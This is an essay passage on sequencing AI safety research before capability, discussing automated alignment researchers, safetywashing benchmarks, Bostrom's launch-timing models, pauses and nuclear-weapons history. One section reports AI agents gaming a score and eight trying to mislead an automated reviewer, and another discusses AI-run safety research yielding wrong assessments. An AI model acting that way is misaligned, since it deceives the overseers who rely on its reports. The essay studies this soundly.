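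The experiment most relevant to sequencing used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The early version had already received some training with alignment data, and the audit measured only those ten failures. But if the result holds more widely, each generation of AI could do much of the known safety work for the next, which is the bootstrapping that Soares's critics hope for.

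It is unclear how widely this holds. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes an earlier experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the strong model's potential in seven days, while nine agents recovered 97% in another five, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models, the improvement was half a point, which was not statistically significant. The agents had apparently exploited quirks of the small models they practised on. The results of the August experiment transferred better, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial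 models usually go through.

The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what it was doing. None of these attempts became a reported result. The blog version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. That limit is right because the agents need a benchmark to improve on, and a failure that nobody has noticed doesn't have one.

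The study bears unexpectedly on Amodei's comparison with bacteria. Several of the target models have only two or three billion parameters, and at least some are almost certainly less capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. Researchers could apparently have learned something about reducing deception and power-seeking from models of that period. They lacked the cheap research labour, which did require the models of 2026. But an agent that can raise a safety score by repeated experiments can presumably raise a capability score the same way, so the same advance may also shorten the time available.

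### More capable models can be harder to study

Several researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that safety research will keep getting easier as models improve. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps establish that the next one is safe, until people hand most of the research over to AI. They argue that even if the AI systems do not deliberately sabotage the work, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

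The argument concerns research tasks with no clear test of success, where human judgment is also unreliable. One is deciding what an experiment implies about a model's real behaviour. Developers can't put a very capable AI in a position to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much can be learned from those results.

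Another problem is combining the evidence. Suppose a dangerous model would pass each of three tests 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all three only 0.1% of the time. If they share a flaw, so that passing one means passing all three, the figure is 10%, a hundred times higher. The overall assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if every individual result is accurate. Research by AI agents may make this worse because many copies of the same model do the work.

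Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think the mistakes of AI agents will be harder for people to spot. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

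In most sciences, researchers find earlier errors through later experiments. In AI alignment, they might find an error only by releasing a dangerous system. The problem also gets harder as AI systems become more capable, because more capable agents produce more complicated research and more capable models can misbehave in more ways, some of them harder to detect.

Better models give researchers more behaviour to study and more help studying it, but their good behaviour in tests may become weaker evidence that they are safe. There may be a period when models are capable enough to show the important failures and still simple enough for people to check. If so, extra time would be most useful then. Nobody has measured how long such a period lasts, and developers' current figures on cheating by models don't settle the question because they include only the cases researchers caught.

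### Does safety research speed up capability?

Doing safety research first makes little sense if the research itself brings the danger closer. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring how much a method improves both a safety score and general capability, such as accuracy on standard tasks. If a model becomes safer mainly because it has become more capable, the method hasn't improved the balance between the two. They want safety researchers to aim for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged.

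It is difficult to make a model safer without also making it more capable. Training a model on what users prefer can make it behave better, but users also prefer smarter answers, so the training partly rewards intelligence. Making a model more truthful has a similar side effect, because much of truthfulness is ordinary accuracy. One proposal is for safety researchers to work on narrower properties, such as whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

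One objection to doing safety research first is that some safety problems can't be studied without more capable models. One reply is that many neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce the capabilities they need. This is sensible advice for an individual researcher, but it relies on other people going ahead, so it can't show that the whole field could do its safety research without more capable AI.

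Two years later, in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, checked whether common safety benchmarks measured anything separate from capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, put the tests on a common scale and found the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

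| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
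| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several supposed safety benchmarks therefore tracked capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did. A company could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also found that, of two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%.

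These correlations show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, not that research on those topics makes models more capable. A high correlation can be good news, because it suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve and doesn't need solving first. The case for doing safety research first is strongest where the correlation is negative. In these models, sycophancy got worse as capability increased, so developers who did nothing about it could expect more of it. But the models date from 2024 or earlier and some were very small, so the pattern may differ in current systems.

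Chen and colleagues adopted part of this approach when they tested capability alongside safety. However, they rejected a method only if capability fell, so a method that made the model both safer and considerably more capable would have passed. Their test protects a product's usefulness, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to know whether capability rose.

Even the full test leaves out two harms. It doesn't measure the effect of a safer model being easier to sell and the revenue paying for a larger one. It also compares amounts of progress, and Soares objects that these can look good while the serial time runs out. A method could improve safety twice as much as capability, pass the test and still shorten a period that the field needed. To claim that their work does more good than harm, researchers have to estimate how much sooner it brings dangerous systems, which no benchmark on a single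 model can measure.

### How much safety work, and when?

Some people call the extra effort needed to make an AI system safe its safety tax. This tax probably varies with capability, and could be highest for systems of intermediate capability. A weak system needs little safety work because it can't do much harm, and a very capable one might need less than expected if safe AI systems do most of the research.

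Suppose four generations of AI arrive a year apart and need 50, 100, 600 and 200 person-years of safety work, and the field supplies 200 person-years a year. If nobody can work on a generation's problems until it arrives, the third takes three years to make safe, so developers have to delay the fourth by two years or go ahead before that work is finished. If researchers can use all the spare capacity of the first two years, they finish 250 person-years of the third generation's work before it arrives, and the necessary delay falls to nine months. If they can start that work only once the second generation exists, they finish 100 person-years early and the delay is a year and a half.

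In this example, Amodei thinks that 2023 belonged to the early period when advance work was barely possible, and that the expensive generation is close. Soares would say that adding researchers can't fit the 600 person-years of work into a year or two, because some of it has to be done in sequence. Both give reasons to slow down before the expensive generation. A much earlier pause helps only if researchers can use the time.

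The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne question whether safety work helps even then, because it may only postpone failure until systems are more dangerous. They argue that better safety measures lead to a worse disaster if every AI system will eventually fail, more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

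The conclusion depends on how likely the later failure is. Suppose a system without safety work fails early and does 10 units of harm, while safety work postpones any failure to a stage where it would do 100. If the later failure is certain, the safety work has made the harm ten times greater. If its probability is below 10%, the safety work has reduced the expected harm. The reply therefore has to be that research can make later failure improbable, not merely delay it. The more harm the later system could do, the larger the required reduction in probability, and for a risk of extinction it would be very large.

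Not all safety research has the effect they describe, either. Research that makes a system fit to release does let developers go further, but research that reveals a hidden danger can give them a reason to stop, and limits on what a system can access reduce the harm if it fails. The argument is most worrying for fixes to known problems, because people may place more trust in a model that passes every existing test, and put it to more powerful uses, while an unknown problem remains. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the related worry that safety work would create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models sooner. They thought that many companies in 2022 did too little safety work for this to be the main problem, but that the field should watch for it later. Automated researchers can now improve ten safety scores in days, so the worry deserves more weight than they gave it.

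### Which research can come first?

Theoretical work can start at any time, and Soares's model is a good reason to start early, even for people who doubt his numbers. Little is lost if the chain of steps that must be done in order turns out to be short. It is also worth starting early on working out which failures to expect, since researchers have correctly predicted several by reasoning from incentives.

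Safety practices and institutions can also be set up early, and often cost less that way. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of the internet, which remains less secure because its early protocols largely ignored security. They also cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. Having methods ready also helps in a crisis, because governments and companies under pressure tend to choose from the ideas they already have. Secure computing facilities, incident reporting and trained outside evaluators can all be prepared in advance.

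Researchers can partly develop training methods in advance by working on weaker models, but the evidence on whether these methods transfer is mixed. They transferred to models up to 4.7 times larger in one experiment and failed on a production model in another. Work on one generation of models seems a reasonable start on the next but a poor guide to a system several generations later.

Researchers can't measure how a particular model behaves until that model exists. But much of this work can be done in parallel, so a large workforce, human or automated, could do it quickly if developers allowed some time between training a model and using it widely. This makes the disagreement between Soares and Amodei narrower than it first appears, because much of the research that does need decades can be done without capable models.

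The exception is a failure that appears only in a capable model and only after days of work. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to be of this kind and fear that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. In their experiment a training run took half an hour, so an agent could fit at most 96 runs into 48 hours. If each trial took three days and depended on the result of the last, 96 trials would take more than nine months. Adding agents would not shorten that, and nobody could start the trials before the model existed.

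## What does waiting cost?

If AI development waits for more safety research, people go on dying of diseases that more capable AI might help cure, and humanity's other dangers persist. The earlier launch example counted all these losses as a 5% discount. To treat them separately, we need to distinguish background risk from transition risk. Background risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts. Each year brings another chance of a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or, for any one person, a fatal illness. People run a transition risk only once, when they make a particular change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. If that goes well, the transition risk is over, and the superintelligence might also remove much of the background risk.

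Suppose that the transition carries a 10% risk of catastrophe this year and a 9.5% risk next year, because of a year's safety research, and that the background risk is 0.2% a year. Going ahead now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting gives 99.8% × 90.5%, or 90.3%, so it is slightly safer. If the background risk were 1% a year, waiting would give only 89.6%, and going ahead now would be safer. A year's delay lowers the total risk when

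p₀ − p₁ > b(1 − p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the transition risks this year and next, and b is the yearly background risk. When the risks are small, this means roughly that the yearly fall in transition risk has to exceed the yearly background risk.

Whether waiting lowers the total risk can change from year to year. If researchers cut the transition risk by a twentieth each year, each reduction is smaller than the last. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, waiting stops lowering the total risk after 19 years, by which time it has fallen from 10% to about 7.4%.

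### A model that counts only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people alive now will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

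He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, equivalent to a 2.5% risk of death each year. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and a failed one would kill everyone immediately. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk x increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so the maximum acceptable risk is about 97%. This limit is high mostly because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. The model also assumes that everyone benefits from success. If only 1% of people did and the rest gained nothing, the limit would be about 25%.

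When the launch can wait for safety research, Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which safety research reduces the transition risk. If the transition risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. If the transition risk is 20% today, people should therefore wait eight months and then launch, accepting a 19% chance that everyone dies.

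| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

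The 31.4-year figure corrects an error in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which gives 14.3 years for that case. A reader found the error by rerunning the model. The optimal delay is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly. It is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or if research achieves almost nothing, because people would die waiting for little benefit.

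Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. For an initial risk of 50%, they change the best delay as follows:

| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
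| Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These assumptions hardly matter if safety research progresses quickly. But if it progresses slowly, the model's answer ranges from no delay to 29 years depending on the assumptions, so the model gives little guidance in the case where people most need it.

The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less time to wait and less to lose if the launch goes badly, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for decades of safety research. Medical progress that doesn't depend on superintelligence would reduce what everyone loses by waiting. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years.

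### Where to put the pause

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build AGI. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems, and in one of his scenarios they reduce the risk by 5% a year. Once AGI exists, they can study the system itself before its release and use it to help them. He assumes that they then reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows to 5% and eventually 2%.

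If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause between building and releasing it lasts about nine months. At an initial risk of 50%, it lasts 1.3 years. If people could also bring AGI forward, Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At an initial risk of 20%, they should skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch about four and a half years sooner at nearly the same risk, roughly 10% instead of 9%.

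Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the finished system and pause late depends on his assumption that safety research would speed up once the system exists. If researchers learned no faster from it than from its predecessors, they would have no reason to hurry. Amodei's experience with today's models somewhat supports the assumption, but Bowkis and colleagues' argument that more capable systems may be harder to check counts against it. A late pause also requires a developer who is able to stop just when the system is most valuable, and Bostrom puts any developer's current lead at a few months.

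In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so at 20% risk it still passes four times out of five. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. This only works if whoever decides would act on a failed test.

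### Whose decision is it?

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he doesn't claim that only existing people matter. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this disclaimer inadequate. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part of the question first, when policymakers might take it as a reason to hurry.

Haggstrom also objects that the model measures people's well-being instead of what they want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. Bostrom does allow for people who value each extra year less than the last, and he argues that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, and concern for grandparents, which favours haste, might roughly cancel out. But that leaves out people who care about humanity continuing after everyone they know has died.

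The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse a dangerous operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Haggstrom thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't give developers permission to act on the result.

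The model also gives equal weight to deaths from disease during a delay and deaths caused by AI, but many people would distinguish between them. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who get cancer from it, whereas a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure harms nobody. Similarly, a developer who launches a dangerous system may kill people, while one who holds back only declines to provide a benefit.

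A government ban is harder to classify because it blocks a benefit that others would provide. Someone who forcibly keeps a surgeon away from a patient harms the patient, and a supporter of faster AI can argue that a ban likewise harms people waiting for cures. But stopping the surgeon could be justified if the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, so the argument against a ban depends on how much risk AI imposes on others. People who judge only by outcomes will give no weight to the distinction between blocking a cure and never developing it, since the patient dies either way.

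### When future generations count

If the aim is to protect humanity's future, ordinary deaths no longer dominate the background risk, because new generations replace the people who die. The main background risk is then the much smaller chance of a catastrophe that ends or permanently damages civilisation. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) puts this at about 0.003% a year, the sum of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. By those figures, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

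The comparison is much closer for risks from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about 8% over the century. A superintelligence might help people through those dangers, which was Bostrom's reason in 2002 for wanting it early. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so McAleese's figures still favour some delay. But he aims only to be right to within a factor of ten, which is accurate enough for a 300-fold gap but not for one of about twelvefold. He concludes that another year of delay might reduce the total risk, but a delay of hundreds of years probably wouldn't.

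Putting these background risks into a calculation like Bostrom's shows how much depends on who counts. Suppose that the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year:

| What counts as background risk | Risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any death of a person alive today | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Catastrophes that end humanity's future, including those from new technologies | About 0.09% | About 30 years | 0.8% |
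| The same without new technologies | About 0.003% | About 62 years | 0.03% |

The calculations behind the longer delays assume that researchers can keep progressing at the same rate for decades, which is doubtful. They are also based only on whether humanity survives, and leave out the good that an earlier success would do. Still, these doubts are not enough to remove such a large contrast. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations if they lowered existential risk.

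A compromise between these extremes is possible. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the case above, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Existing people's life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. A delay of at least four years was best in every scenario, including those where Bostrom's original answer was to launch immediately.

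Someone who cares about the future may still have reason to proceed before safety is nearly certain. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors should accept even larger risks, and warned that spreading safety techniques might therefore sometimes fail to reduce existential risk.

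The economist Matt Clancy asked a similar question about science as a whole in 2023. His model weighs the benefits of science for health and income against the danger that new biological knowledge will help people cause worse pandemics. He estimated the danger using forecasts from a tournament of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. If he set aside the possibility that such a pandemic would end advanced civilisation, the expected returns to science were strongly positive. If he included it, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used, since they differed widely, and, as in Bostrom's analysis, on how much he valued the long-run future. His model concerns biological risk, so it doesn't show how fast AI should advance.

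### Would a pause make later progress more abrupt?

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later. It might exempt military projects or turn into a permanent ban. Unused computing power might also build up during the pause (a "hardware overhang"), which could make the first model afterward an unusually big jump, and society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. He doesn't test this last claim by modeling it.

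Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. Without a pause, developers train a model each year with twice the computing power of the last. After a three-year pause, the first new model uses eight times as much as the last one before the pause. If developers catch up completely, an AI system due in year five still arrives in year five, so the pause has made progress more abrupt without delaying that system.

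The leap would be eightfold only if companies kept adding computing power at the old rate, even though they couldn't use it to train larger models. They might, because customers would still want to use existing AI, but a ban on larger models would remove one of the main reasons to buy more chips. If the pause slowed the doubling to once every two years, the leap would be 2.8-fold.

Computing power also has to be what limits progress. If developers need to learn from each model before they can build the next, they can't make up three years of missing experience just by buying chips. Finally, the pause has to end all at once, with no limits on the size of new training runs to make the catching up more gradual. The length of the pause matters too. At the original rate of doubling, available computing power would grow by only about 70% during a nine-month pause of the kind Bostrom favours.

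McAleese worries more about how many organisations could build a superintelligence once hardware became cheap than about a sudden leap. Many could do so even if progress stayed gradual, because this requires only that chips keep getting cheaper. Small teams might have no money for safety work, and governments would find it harder to track all the organisations. Slowing hardware progress would help, but chipmakers have strong reasons to resist, so McAleese thinks it is more feasible to restrict large amounts of AI hardware to trustworthy organisations.

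## Have dangerous technologies arrived whoever held back?

Accepting the losses from a delay makes sense only if the technology then comes later. People who doubt that holding back delays a technology often point to history, in which anyone who held back seems to have been overtaken by someone who didn't. "It would have come anyway" can mean that someone would have built the technology one day or that someone would have built it the same year, and the historical evidence for the two claims differs greatly in strength.

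### Why invention can look inevitable

Much of the evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out the modern way of smelting aluminium without knowing of the other's work. By 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 such cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that these cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem.

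The technological completion conjecture, Sandberg's starting point, extends this idea to every important capability that technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which piles grow first, but the box fills up if they keep pouring.

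Bostrom saw two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach no matter how long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. The conjecture also doesn't specify when a capability will arrive. Bostrom allowed that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time or not at all, and that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

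Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. They claim that people will invent much the same things, in "roughly the same order" and by much the same means, whatever anyone chooses. As evidence, they cite independent discoveries and isolated civilisations that converged on similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies, much as the Spanish did. They think AI follows the same pattern. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

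People who think dangerous technologies arrive whoever holds back argue that nuclear power and human cloning are weak counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do much the same job. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint shows little. They argue that the claim should be tested on technologies that offer large, quick advantages and have no good substitute. Nuclear weapons spread despite efforts to stop them, and smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the nineteenth century even though exporting the machines was illegal. The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

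### What inevitability leaves open

Barnett and his co-authors concede that bans can delay a technology. This concession matters more to the sequencing argument than the rest of their essay, because the argument requires only a delay long enough for safety research to make a difference. They also urge people to speed up automation so that new cures reach the billions of people alive today. That advice assumes that people can change when a technology arrives, and if they can make it arrive ten years sooner, it's hard to see why they couldn't delay it by as much.

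The Aztec example also supports the opposite conclusion. The Aztecs and the Spanish had many technologies in common, but only the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships. Perhaps the Aztecs would have developed all three eventually, but the Spanish conquered them within two years. Which society had these technologies first therefore mattered greatly to the Aztecs.

Like Sandberg, Bostrom (2019) thinks timing matters even for inevitable technologies. If a protective technology can't come before the dangerous one, a shorter gap between them gives other countermeasures, or luck, a better chance of preventing disaster. Society may also be better able to cope if the dangerous technology arrives later. But he warns that delay doesn't solve the problem if attack remains permanently easier than defence.

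Merton's own account of discovery also allows for delay. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers a problem needs before someone is likely to solve it within a given period. Merton warned that if funders cut the number too far, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was addressing governments that wanted to avoid duplicated research, but cutting the number of researchers would also work for people who wanted to delay a discovery.

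Suppose four teams are trying to build something, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding in any year. On average, the first success comes after about 2.9 years. If one team stops, the average rises to 3.7 years, and if only one team continues, it rises to 10. Even that one team has a 99.5% chance of succeeding within 50 years, so the technology is almost inevitable in the long run, but the average wait grows with each team that stops. In practice, the remaining teams might speed up to take the place of the one that left, or slow down because they have one fewer rival, so the delay could be smaller or larger.

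Lists of independent discoveries also make them look more common than they are, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person had. The economist Matt Clancy reviews more systematic evidence in New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects are beaten to their result. Structural biologists who work out the shapes of proteins register their results confidentially before publishing, so duplicates can be counted, and the figure there is 2.9%. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance per year of being picked up by someone else, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67%.

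Isolation has a similar effect. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the two sides' research topics diverged further each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

These figures don't transfer directly to AI. They count every idea equally, but New Things Under the Sun says independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Many companies already expect more capable AI to be big, so someone else is far more likely to take up an abandoned approach to it than an abandoned idea about a protein. But some of the ideas behind more capable AI may have been less obvious, and a general method that many people are pursuing can still depend on a step that only a few would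 have found soon.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change, not about material facts. That seems right about whether humanity will eventually build a given technology, which nobody can check, but less so about whether a particular decision to hold back changed anything within ten years, which historians can investigate at least roughly.

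### The atomic bomb

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. The New York Review of Books recounts that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's experiments in Germany led to the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, and that there was evidence of German interest in heavy water, which some reactors use. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left his wife behind in Poland when Germany invaded. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him, he joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

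The Germans stopped racing to build an atomic bomb in 1942. At about the time the Americans committed to building one, German officials decided that it would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to manage it either. Over the next two years, American intelligence gathered more and more signs that the German project was small. German scientists believed they were far ahead. According to Bernstein and Cassidy, the news of Hiroshima stunned the scientists whom the Allies had interned, and they then made up the story that they had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler.

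Rotblat had doubts from early on, but worried that the Germans might find a shortcut. He says in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) that he resigned as soon as he learned, towards the end of 1944, that they had given up long before. He and James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, as he recalls in an account on the Nuclear Museum's website. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and first explained his reasons publicly four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

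His departure made no noticeable difference to the bomb, which the Americans tested seven months later. Few of his colleagues asked whether they should continue, according to the CERN Courier, although Germany was close to defeat and people at Los Alamos knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Fear of a rival had started the project, but once thousands of people were working on it, it no longer depended on that fear. The outcome doesn't settle whether it was wrong to keep working in those circumstances.

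The effect of stopping the whole American project is much less certain. Germany would not have built a bomb before it surrendered. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually, but Stalin made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design that spies had supplied. The Americans had shown their next rival that a bomb was possible and, unintentionally, how to make one. Without the American project, a Soviet bomb would very likely have come later, perhaps by several years.

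Bostrom uses the same history for a thought experiment in which physicists found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and ruling it out would have taken ten more years of research. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but Bostrom thinks they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. In hindsight, they would have been risking everyone's life to beat an opponent who had dropped out of the race.

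### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led some American scientists and officials to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds or thousands of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. In the committee's report of 30 October, all eight members present opposed the programme, even though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

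Six of the members responded to the argument that the Soviets might succeed in building the weapon. They replied that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They argued that the country would be safe enough without the weapon even if a rival built it, and that holding back might set an example.

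The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to promise not to build one. They thought that even without inspections, physical evidence would probably reveal a rival's programme once it approached a test. The United States could then end its own restraint if another country broke its promise.

President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, so nobody knows how the Soviets would have responded to restraint. They had already begun work on their own. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American renunciation for a trick or for weakness. The committee's critics were probably right on that point.

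Whether restraint would have been dangerous is a separate question. The Americans tested their first large hydrogen device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion and yielded about 400 kilotons. The Americans had already tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, so the Soviet device gave the Soviets no more destructive power per bomb than the Americans already had. The Soviets tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

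The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb to their first test. If they had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953, at the same pace they would have tested theirs in May 1956, six months after the Soviets' two-stage bomb. During those six months, they would have had more than 2,000 atomic weapons, against roughly 200 for the Soviets. This assumes that each side would have worked at the same speed without the other's example, which is doubtful, but a disastrous Soviet lead seems unlikely. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, came to a similar view in his 1976 book *The Advisors*.

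Going ahead quickly also meant testing weapons that nobody fully understood. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, and at most 8. They assumed that only one of the device's two kinds of lithium would react. As Bostrom recounts, the other kind reacted too, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. More time for calculation might have prevented this, whether or not the Soviets were building the same weapon.

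### Biological weapons

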